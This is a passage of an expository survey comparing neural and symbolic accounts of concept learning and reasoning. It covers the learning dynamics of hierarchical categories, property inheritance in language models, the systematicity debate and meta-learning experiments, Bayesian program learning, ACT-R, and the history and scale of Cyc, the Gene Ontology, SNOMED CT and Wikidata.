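Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into modes that add up to the original. Each mode has a pattern over the items, a matching pattern over the properties, and a strength s. To find the strength of "bird versus fish", whose pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), one multiplies each entry in a row by the matching entry in the pattern and adds up the products. The seven rows give 0, 2, −2, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The squares of these sums add up to 12 and the squares of the pattern's entries add up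 to 4, so s² is 12/4 = 3. For "robin versus canary", with the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), only the red breast and the yellow colour contribute, and s² is 2/2 = 1. Bird versus fish is the stronger mode because whole classes share the properties of flying and swimming.

Let a be the strength that the network has learned so far for a mode. It starts at a tiny value ε and ends at s. Because the two tables multiply each other, each one grows in proportion to the other, and the result is

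τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so strong modes take off first. The time until a is within ε of its final value is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

A network with a single table obeys τ da/dt = s − a instead, which gives t = τ ln(s/ε). There s appears only inside the logarithm and hardly matters. With ε = 0.001, the times are:

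| Mode | Strength s | Two tables | One table |
|---|---|---|---|
| common to all four | 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| bird versus fish | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| robin versus canary | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| salmon versus eel | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

The network with two weight matrices learns to tell birds from fish well before it can tell a robin from a canary, whereas the network with one learns everything at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues prove that broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones in hierarchical data generally. Their formula for the course of learning assumes that training starts from very small weights and that the inputs for different items have nothing in common.

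The theory also predicts a kind of temporary mistake that a network with one table never makes. After training, the score for "a robin is yellow" is 0, the sum of 0.25 from the first mode, 0.25 from bird versus fish and −0.5 from robin versus canary. But the network learns the negative part last, so the score rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ, against 0.53 for a yellow canary, before falling back to 0. Children likewise temporarily believe things that they cannot have observed, such as that worms have bones.

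Typicality follows from the same mathematics. An item's value in a mode's pattern measures how typical the item is, and the network responds more strongly to items with larger values. If the canary could not fly, its value in the bird-versus-fish pattern would be lower than the robin's.

Saxe and colleagues also calculate when a network can discover a class that nobody has pointed out. Suppose that K items out of N belong to it, that L properties out of M are characteristic of it, and that such a property occurs with probability p inside the class and q elsewhere. The network learns the class only if

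(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KL / √(NM)

is greater than 1. If the first factor is 1, a class of 40 items with 40 characteristic properties is learnable among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, since 1,600/1,265 is about 1.26.

The theory explains naming less well. People usually call a robin a bird, and they do so faster than they call it an animal or a robin. In an ordinary hierarchy, however, the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest class. Saxe and colleagues can produce an advantage for the middle level, such as bird, only by assuming that classes at that level are unusually different from each other. The frequency of names in everyday speech, which Rogers and McClelland stress, may explain part of the effect.

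### Kinds and properties are not a knowledge graph

All these results concern items and their properties, which are only part of what an ontology describes. One could fit the family from the first section into such a table by treating "parent of Nina" as a property of Tom, but nothing would connect the column for Nina to the row for "parent of Nina". The network could not use what it had learned about Nina to answer a question about Tom's child, and it could not represent "child of" as the inverse of "parent of".

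Arbitrary relations also lack the structure that makes the theory interesting. If each of a thousand people has a different, randomly chosen employer, no two people share a property, and every mode has a strength of exactly 1. The theory then predicts that the network learns all the facts at the same speed and generalises from none of them. Rumelhart's network takes a relation as input, but it has only four relations, and it outputs a property or a class name rather than an entity that could be the subject of another query. Hinton's family-tree network came closer to a knowledge graph because its outputs were people. The success of these models is therefore good evidence that networks can learn a class hierarchy and let members inherit properties, but not that they can model an RDF graph.

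These models of human semantic memory also start from properties that a researcher has already listed. Rogers and McClelland acknowledged a limitation in the features they used. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, by Jain, Lake and Gureckis, adapts the model to work from raw image pixels.

### Language models and property inheritance

Language models are a harder test because they learn from text rather than from tables of properties. In a 1998 study, Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Sloman suggested that people may compute similarity instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

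*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four small open-weight models on the same question. A typical prompt asked whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. The word was invented so that the models could not rely on stored facts. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a class and one of its members. In the other half, the second item was not a member and was either very similar to the class, like a bee to birds, or very dissimilar, like a cabinet. The similarity measure came from people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out.

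| Model | Correct answers | Correlation of "yes" with similarity | Intervention succeeds, all pairs | Intervention succeeds, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the models' answers clearly depended on class membership. The correlations exaggerate the role of similarity, because members are on average more similar to their class than non-members are. But even among true members, the models extended the property more readily to those that resembled the class, as Sloman found people do.

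Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the part of a model's internal vectors that records whether one thing is a kind of another. They replaced it with the corresponding part from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed as it should. This intervention worked for most pairs, but much less often for misleading ones, where a member is unlike its class or a non-member is like it. They conclude that the models' vectors entangle class membership with similarity. Some of the drop may occur simply because the models tend to answer misleading pairs wrongly even without the intervention.

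A reasoner would give the same answer for penguins as for robins only if the premise were about all birds. The prompts said "birds are daxable", which, like "birds fly", can be true even if penguins are an exception, so it is sensible to be less sure about penguins. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Rodriguez and colleagues tested no human subjects and Sloman's experiments did not include non-members such as bees. These studies therefore don't show whether similarity would mislead people in the same way.

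People also extend properties from one member of a class to another. If they are told that robins have sesamoid bones, they expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. An ontology would not entail anything about sparrows or whales from that fact about robins. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues that found broadly human-like patterns of this kind in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models were trained on text about robins and sparrows, so it is hard to know where the patterns came from.

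Sobotka and colleagues therefore invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. Entities on the same branch shared properties, and all the names and properties were made-up words. The researchers then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, on data that included ordinary sentences stating each fact. These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens, and none mentioned the tree. One further property appeared with only one entity. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to that property for the entity's nearest neighbour, and compared it with the probability of properties that belonged to entities in other classes.

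The models extended the property more strongly to members of the same class than to members of other classes. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so the models must have inferred the classes from those properties. In OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, a clustering program could reconstruct the whole tree from the entities' internal vectors after the training, but not before. The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts this result, although their network was far simpler.

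Larger models did this less well. With the same training data, the preference for the right class was strongest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and stronger in OLMo 2 with one billion parameters than with seven billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises each fact so quickly that it has less need to group the entities. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster. However, the test used only eight entities in a perfectly regular tree, whereas real classes overlap and have exceptions.

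The models also lost the learned classes easily. The preference faded once the training data no longer included sentences about the entities. When the researchers trained a model on a second tree that regrouped the same entities, it gradually forgot the first tree and learned the second less well than a model that had not been trained on the first. Giving examples of a different grouping in the prompt was more effective, and after enough of them, the models followed the prompt rather than the classes in their weights.

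## Neural and symbolic models of human reasoning and learning

People can combine general knowledge into thoughts they have never had before and learn a new concept from a single example. For decades, the most detailed explanations of these abilities used symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not provide an alternative, and researchers still design experiments to test that argument.

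### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Human thought is systematic and productive. It is systematic because anybody who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. It is productive because there is no fixed limit on how many different thoughts a person can have.
2. A mind that builds its thoughts out of reusable symbols is bound to have both properties.
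3. A network is bound to have them only if it implements a symbol system.
4. A network that implements a symbol system is not a rival theory of thought. It describes what the symbols run on, as a wiring diagram describes a computer but not its programs.

If all four hold, a theory of thought has to be a theory about symbols, whatever the brain is made of.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like that. Inference is systematic too, since anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q".

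Productivity is harder to establish because nobody can understand a sentence of a million words. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory and attention, and point out that people do better with pencil and paper. Rumelhart and McClelland had objected that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and its longer nursery-rhyme versions, which also have clauses inside clauses. They argue mainly from systematicity, which doesn't depend on sentences of unlimited length.

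The second premise explains systematicity by shared parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then either one can come before the verb and the other after it. RDF is systematic in the same way, because a name that can be the subject of a triple can also be the object of one. But this particular grammar guarantees systematicity, not the use of symbols. A symbolic program could have a rule that allows "John" only before the verb, and it would then be unable to form one of the two sentences, a kind of gap that people don't have.

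The third premise has a similar weakness. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticise a proposal in which a thought is a set of active features such as "John as agent" and "the girl as patient". Nothing connects "John as agent" with "John as patient", so a network could have one without the other. This proves only that networks can lack systematicity, because training might supply the connection, as the choice of grammar does in a symbol system.

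Another of their arguments is less convincing now. They held that one can add memory to a symbolic machine without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. But a transformer that writes out its reasoning can use the text as extra memory without changing its weights, though this memory is limited by the length of text it can process.

*Systematicity redux* calls the third and fourth premises a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to a language of thought. A language of thought is an inner code that combines symbols much as sentences combine words.

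### The two classic replies

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some critics denied that the alleged regularities are real, while others tried to explain them with networks. Smolensky took the second approach with tensor products. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, added that many networks already had structured representations, so the disagreement could not be about structure itself. Several candidate models existed by the mid-1990s, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. When a designer builds the structure in by hand, Fodor and Pylyshyn can always answer that the result implements symbols.

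Critics who doubted the regularities argued that people are less systematic than a grammar. Smolensky suggested that even "coffee" has a somewhat different representation in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that reasoning requires constant meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Two similar relations would not be enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but rabbits being furrier than Ferraris implies nothing about speed. This is a good objection to networks that represent a relation differently in each context. But people don't always reason consistently either. Hampton found that they sometimes accepted two links in a chain of classes and denied the conclusion.

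### Learning an invented language

Both sides relied mainly on thought experiments about what people can do. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and networks on the same task, a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | red, green, blue | dax: red |
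| fep | repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep: red red red |
| blicket | put the second colour between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax: green red green |
| kiki | reverse the order of its two sides | dax kiki lug: blue red |

Participants had to work out the meanings from 14 examples and then interpret ten new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green red green, and "kiki" puts the blue circle in front, so the answer is blue green red green.

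The 25 participants gave the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern. Some people translated each word into one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. Others kept the circles in the order of the words, ignoring the reversal that "kiki" requires.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, which means practising on many small learning problems to get better at learning. Each of the 100,000 practice problems had its own randomly generated grammar, with 14 examples and ten questions. Because the meanings changed with each problem, the network could not store them in its weights and had to work them out from the examples. This is close to transferring a rule to new names, which Saba said networks could not do.

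The best network from ten training runs, tested on a new grammar with its weights fixed, was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and 77.8% of the time on longer answers. It also made the same types of mistake as people, although one-to-one translations made up 56% of its errors and 24% of people's. The resemblance was partly deliberate, because Lake and Baroni had sometimes presented a typical human mistake as the correct answer during training, about as often as people make one.

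To compare models more strictly, they calculated the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to the human answers. Scores closer to zero are better. In a second task, 29 other people guessed the meaning of seven instructions without seeing any examples.

| Model | Learning from examples | Free guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic, with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
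| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Meta-learning on correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Meta-learning with human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |

On the first task, a symbolic model with the correct grammar and the same biases did as well as the network. The network did better only on the free guesses, where it could learn patterns that nobody had written into the symbolic model.

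Lake and Baroni also tried meta-learning on two standard tests of generalisation. In one, a network sees the command "jump" only on its own and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". Meta-learning reduced the error rate from 99% to 0.2%. But the error rate was 100% on questions that needed longer answers or new sentence structures. The networks learned to use new words systematically, but were productive only within the kinds of problem they had practised.

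The experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot behave systematically. It does not show whether the trained network implements a symbol system, because the network's answers alone are not enough to determine this.

### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer counts as such, because neural networks now behave the same way. One example is productivity, the ability to produce new combinations. Even in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Later models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have seen in training.

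The match is imperfect. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspellings or a change of tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which is closer to relying on memorized phrases than to following general rules. But people are not ideal reasoners either, since they, like language models, judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to give symbols and networks different roles in explaining the mind. Marr's levels separate why something works from how it works. Aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while its feathers, muscles and bones explain how. The computational level describes a problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level describes the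 physical parts. Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level and networks at the algorithmic level. Logic would then define which conclusions follow from a set of premises, and a network-like process in the brain would usually find them, though beliefs would sometimes cause errors.

They do not think symbols are dispensable. The networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems, and this training seems critical to their abilities. The argument removes a reason for believing that people think in symbols, but it does not establish that they think in some other way, since a network and a person could reach the same answer by different means.

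R. Thomas McCoy, an author of the 2025 paper, and colleagues go further in a 2026 paper. They argue that symbols are also part of the mechanism inside networks. Eliminativists believe that successful networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, and implementationalists believe that such networks must run an exact symbol system. McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, their name for an intermediate position that Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, a network's symbols are real but approximate, and they would become exact only in some limit, such as unlimited training or numerical precision.

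Their evidence comes from the DISCOVER experiments, in which role- and filler-based edits to GPT-OSS's vectors worked about 90% of the time. A success rate this high is hard to explain if symbols describe only the problem. The failures are weaker evidence that the symbols are approximate, since a poor fit of the researchers' formula may have caused some of them. Limitivism is therefore better supported as an account of language models than a division that leaves symbols out of the mechanism. Nobody has yet tested it on human brains in this way.

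Orderly representations also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that gives each word a vector. According to the original report, which others have questioned, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec only stores a table of vectors, so if "queen" had been missing from its training text, nothing would have moved the entry for "queen" to the right place.

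*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) treats symbols mainly as tools for communication, which people also use to guide and explain their own thinking. It cites brain scans in which a concept evokes similar activity whether people see an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture. The pattern for "celery" is also closer to the one for "tomato" than to the one for "airplane". This is good evidence that the brain represents more similar word meanings with more similar activity, but it has little bearing on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which is about how meanings combine.

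### The case for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the language of thought with experiments rather than with the old argument from systematicity. They list six typical properties:

- separate parts for an object and its features;
- roles that stay the same whatever fills them;
- a division into subject and predicate;
- logical operators such as "not" and "or";
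- availability for automatic inference;
- abstract content, such as "bottle" without any particular shape.

A format need not have all six, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties tend to occur together.

Some of their best evidence comes from vision. People who track several moving objects can lose track of an object's colour while still following the object. In visual memory, they forget colour and orientation independently, and they sometimes attach a remembered feature to the wrong object. If the mind stored each object as a single picture, people should not forget or misplace individual features so easily. The effects also occur when people repeat words aloud, which keeps them from describing the objects to themselves, so the effects probably don't depend on language.

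Other evidence comes from an experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learned invented concepts such as "wudsy", the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers compared models with different built-in vocabularies. Those that relied on similarity to earlier examples predicted people's answers poorly. Models with "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better, and adding "every" and "some" improved them further. However, such concepts suit logical models, and everyday classes such as "bird" rarely have such definitions.

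In a geometry study, French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling tried to pick the odd shape out of a group. A model that lists discrete geometric properties matched their performance better than image-recognition networks did. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that transformers or meta-learning might eventually do as well. The comparison is therefore evidence against only the networks tested.

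They also deny that tensor products provide a language of thought, because the original parts do not keep their identity in the combined vector. In the earlier example of cats chasing dogs, the vector for "cats" does not appear in the grid, although unbinding recovers it exactly. The disagreement is over whether a part has to be present in the combined vector or only recoverable from it. Recoverable parts seem to be enough to explain what people can do, because the rest of the system can use a part either way.

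Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that three features of the language-of-thought hypothesis (separate parts, independent roles and logical operators) all lead to predictions that fit human thinking badly. Lupyan sees the hypothesis as a description of how thought ought to work.

### Characters as programs

Some symbolic models of learning treat a concept as a small program. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applies this idea, called Bayesian program learning, to handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A character's program specifies which pen strokes to make and how to join them. Each time the program runs, it draws the character slightly differently, as a person would.

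To learn a character from one image, the system looks for programs with a high value of

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program).

The first factor on the right measures how well the program explains the image, and the second measures how plausible the program was beforehand. For example, either two crossing lines or four short lines that meet in the middle could produce a plus sign. If characters usually have few strokes, the second factor favours the two crossing lines.

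In the main test, Bayesian program learning saw one drawing of a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Its error rate was 3.3%, which *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) describes as comparable to people's. It could also draw new examples, which judges often could not tell from human drawings. Later networks are hard to compare with it because most were tested on an easier version that mixes alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that Bayesian program learning had held the record on the harder, single-alphabet version among systems trained without artificially enlarged data.

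Before it learned a new character from one example, the system had already built a library of strokes from recorded pen movements. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* points out that the system's designers also supplied the basic symbols and the ways of combining them. Nobody has an equally complete set of parts for concepts such as "marriage" or "debt".

### Timing and errors in ACT-R

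ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues have developed over several decades, is a symbolic model of the whole process of carrying out a task. It stores facts as small bundles of symbols, such as "3 plus 4 is 7", and skills as if–then rules with variables. By default, each rule takes 50 milliseconds to apply.

Numbers attached to the facts determine how quickly the model can retrieve them. In the simplest version, the retrieval time is

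F / (t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each earlier use of the fact, and F is a constant that researchers fit to the data. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, takes F/0.1 = 10F. After 400 seconds it takes 20F, but if the person used it four times at about that point, it takes only 5F. The model therefore predicts that practice makes people faster and that delay slows them down, and by how much.

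Errors come from random noise in these numbers. Sometimes the model cannot retrieve a fact, and sometimes it retrieves a similar one instead, for example answering 8 to 3 + 4 because it retrieved the fact for 3 + 5. An ontology has nothing comparable, since it either entails a triple or does not. ACT-R predicts behaviour well because it uses graded quantities as well as symbols. Researchers also usually write the rules for each task themselves, so a good fit partly reflects how well they understood the task.

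### The gap in training data

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn their language from 10 million to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions. Even one trillion is 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Language models trained on amounts closer to a child's have less impressive linguistic abilities.

The raw ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Language models also learn far more facts than any child, and the capacity experiments found that facts take many repetitions to store. Children can also see, touch and ask questions. But extra sensory input has not closed the gap for current designs. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on video from head-mounted cameras do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

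A more likely explanation is that children have better inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions over others. If two learners are told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one might guess "3, 4 → 5" because the numbers continue, and the other "3, 4 → 3" because the 3 stays at the end. Both guesses fit the example. A learner whose biases suit its environment needs fewer examples to find the right rule.

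Meta-learning can give a network such biases, and Griffiths and colleagues cite a network that could then learn formal languages from small numbers of examples. But meta-learning also requires data. Lake and Baroni's network saw about 2.4 million practice examples, while their participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment. That is far too much practice to represent childhood, though if it represents evolution, it is not part of what a child has to learn. Lake and Baroni say they model adult skill, not how people acquire it.

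The strongest remaining argument for built-in structure is that people learn from much less data than neural networks do. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning from so little data might require a predisposition towards symbols. But the built-in structure need not be symbolic, since a network could also start with useful weights.

### What makes a good model of cognition

Engineers want a model to give correct answers, while psychologists also want it to make the mistakes people make, take longer where people do, learn from what people experience, and be understandable.

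| Criterion | Language models | Networks with meta-learning | Bayesian program models | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | high on a very wide range of tasks | high on practised kinds of task | human level in narrow domains | depends on the rules supplied |
| Errors | some human, some not | human if training includes them | human if designers add biases | predicts slips and forgetting |
| Timing | no direct prediction | no direct prediction | program length can predict it | predicts it in milliseconds |
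| Realistic data | far too much text | few examples after vast practice | few examples, built-in parts | little data, hand-written rules |
| Intelligibility | low | low | high | high |

A more accurate model can be worse at predicting human behavior. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the symbolic model that made only random slips followed the correct grammar more closely than the one with human biases, but it predicted people's responses less well. Similarly, an OWL reasoner that never makes mistakes is a poor model of human reasoning because people do make them.

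Reaction times are particularly difficult to model with transformers, which use the same number of layers for an easy word as for a hard one. Researchers therefore need a further assumption to derive reaction times, for instance that people are slower when the model is less certain. Program models can use the length of the program instead. In one study of geometric shapes, program length predicted how long people needed to memorise a shape and to recognise it afterwards.

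Griffiths and colleagues consider intelligibility essential, because a network that nobody can interpret has no value as a theory. Researchers have made some progress in tracing how a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model uses components that detect the repeated name and suppress it, but this explanation often fails when the sentence's grammar changes slightly. Fine-tuning a language model on data from psychology experiments could improve its predictions of human behaviour, but would not show whether the model reaches its answers the way people do.

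## Hand-built ontologies and combined systems in use

The sceptics doubt that networks can hold relational knowledge at scale, but scale is also a challenge for ontologies. People have to write the axioms and keep them up to date, and software has to reason over them fast enough to be useful. The most ambitious attempt to build an ontology for all of common sense is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and directed for the rest of his life.

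### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc was meant to contain common knowledge that people rarely write down. Lenat (1995) gave the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat planned to have people enter millions of such facts and rules by hand to prime a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading and running its own experiments.

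Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the team's ontologists found such knowledge by taking random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". Saba's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase is a puzzle of the same kind. An ontologist would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that still usually holds, such as "animals have heads".

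Cyc would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to state that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. The team instead wrote one general rule: two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

Even so, Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. The blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that puts the result at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, this comes to roughly eight minutes and $7 per assertion, including the work on the software. A symbolic system can grow only as fast as people can put what they know into formal statements, a problem researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. When Lenat's company, Cycorp, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because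 the work became less coherent.

Reasoning speed was another obstacle. Cyc's language is a higher-order logic, which can express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes. A general theorem prover for such a language is extremely slow. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row had fallen back on the prover and run out of time, so the team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores every consequence of each transitive relation in advance, so it can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc gained speed by giving up completeness, so it may fail to find a conclusion that its axioms entail.

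Cycorp paid for the project partly by selling services. It had 54 employees besides Lenat in 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes work for banks on detecting insider trading. In one case, Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps, and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient database.

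Liu judges Cyc a failure because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, acknowledges that many people who know of Cyc dismiss it, but he admires Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Lenat and Marcus value Cyc because users can inspect its answers step by step and because its language can express most of what people say. The critics judge it against its original goal of building a machine that learns by itself.

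The critics of Cyc have the better case on scale. After 30 million assertions, people still had to supply its knowledge. Its common-sense reasoning is harder to judge, because Cycorp published little about Cyc's abilities and didn't test it on public benchmarks.

### Ontologies with narrower aims

Several other hand-built resources have become standard tools. Biologists use the Gene Ontology to look up what genes do and to interpret experiments, and its figures come from *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025). SNOMED CT supplies the clinical terms for many electronic health records. The size given for it below is the figure Changalidis and Härmä used in their memorisation experiment. The Wikidata figure, from early 2025, comes from the encyclopedia site EncycloReader.

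| Resource | Size | Who maintains it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 39,906 terms; 1,135,364 annotations backed by experiments | expert curators in a consortium | infers links between terms from their definitions |
| SNOMED CT | more than a million relations | SNOMED International, with partner organisations | sorts concepts into a hierarchy from their definitions |
| Wikidata | 1.65 billion statements | a community of editors | mostly left to whoever writes the query |

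In the Gene Ontology, an annotation links a gene to a term and records the evidence. If a gene has "DNA-binding transcription factor activity", it also has "transcription regulator activity", because the first term is a subtype of the second. Curators don't have to enter all the links between terms by hand, because many terms have logical definitions. *The Gene Ontology Resource* explains that a reasoner can use these definitions to work out how the terms are related.

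The bottleneck exists here too. The experimental annotations come from more than 185,000 papers, and in three years curators added new ones from about 15,000 papers. Curators also infer functions from related genes in other species. With these inferred annotations, 84% of human protein-coding genes have at least one reviewed function. Only 47% have all three kinds of information that the ontology covers: what the gene's product does, where in the cell it does so, and which larger process it belongs to. Over the same three years, the consortium added 768 terms to the ontology and retired 4,173 others, many of which were redundant or imprecise.

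SNOMED CT has a new international release every month. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) points users to a toolkit that converts the terminology to OWL and classifies it, computing from the definitions which concepts fall under which others. The definitions use a light description logic, so classification takes only polynomial time. The National Library of Medicine (2026), which publishes the American edition, offers files that list both direct and indirect links in the hierarchy. Software can then, like Cyc with places, look up an ancestor without following a chain of links. The American edition also maps more than 142,000 concepts to ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes.

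Wikidata is far larger and has looser rules. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) reports 8.08 billion RDF triples in a simplified export, a count that includes the triples RDF uses for names and descriptions. The public query service doesn't add entailed triples in advance, so someone looking for all mammals has to write a query that follows "subclass of" for any number of steps.

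Wikidata's query service has outgrown its software. In *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, Bluerasberry (2026) explains that Amazon hired the developers of its database engine, Blazegraph, which has had no major update since 2015. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting the service's data into two graphs, one of them for descriptions of scholarly articles, which make up about a third of all items. A question about both researchers and their papers therefore needs a two-part query, which Bluerasberry calls too difficult in practice. Bluerasberry, who works on Wikidata at a university and has an interest in its growth, also reports that Wikidata turned away new users and large data projects for ten years because it lacked capacity.

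The problem seems to be slow planning and an ageing engine, Blazegraph, since other engines can hold the whole graph. OpenLink Software loaded the graph's 8.08 billion triples in 11 hours, and the University of Freiburg hosts an unsplit copy on an engine called QLever. The Foundation plans to move to a new engine by summer 2027. Bluerasberry says the two candidates have 10 to 100 times Blazegraph's capacity, though a reader objected that the benchmarks didn't include many simultaneous users or constant edits.

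### What explicit axioms provide, and what they cost

An explicit derivation lets people trace an answer. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can answer yes from a handful of axioms: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. Cyc can print this chain with the source of every fact and rule. In the insider-trading case, an investigator could see that the suspicion depended on one weak rule, that people who sit next to each other know each other, and check whether these two did. A language model can also write out a chain of reasons, but nothing guarantees that the chain produced its answer.

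Logic guarantees that if the axioms are true, so are the conclusions. This guarantee is weaker when the axioms have exceptions, as nearly all of Cyc's do. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc deals with this by collecting arguments for and against an answer and preferring the more specific ones. OWL has no default rules that allow exceptions, so its guarantee is firmer, but people building OWL ontologies have to find axioms that always hold.

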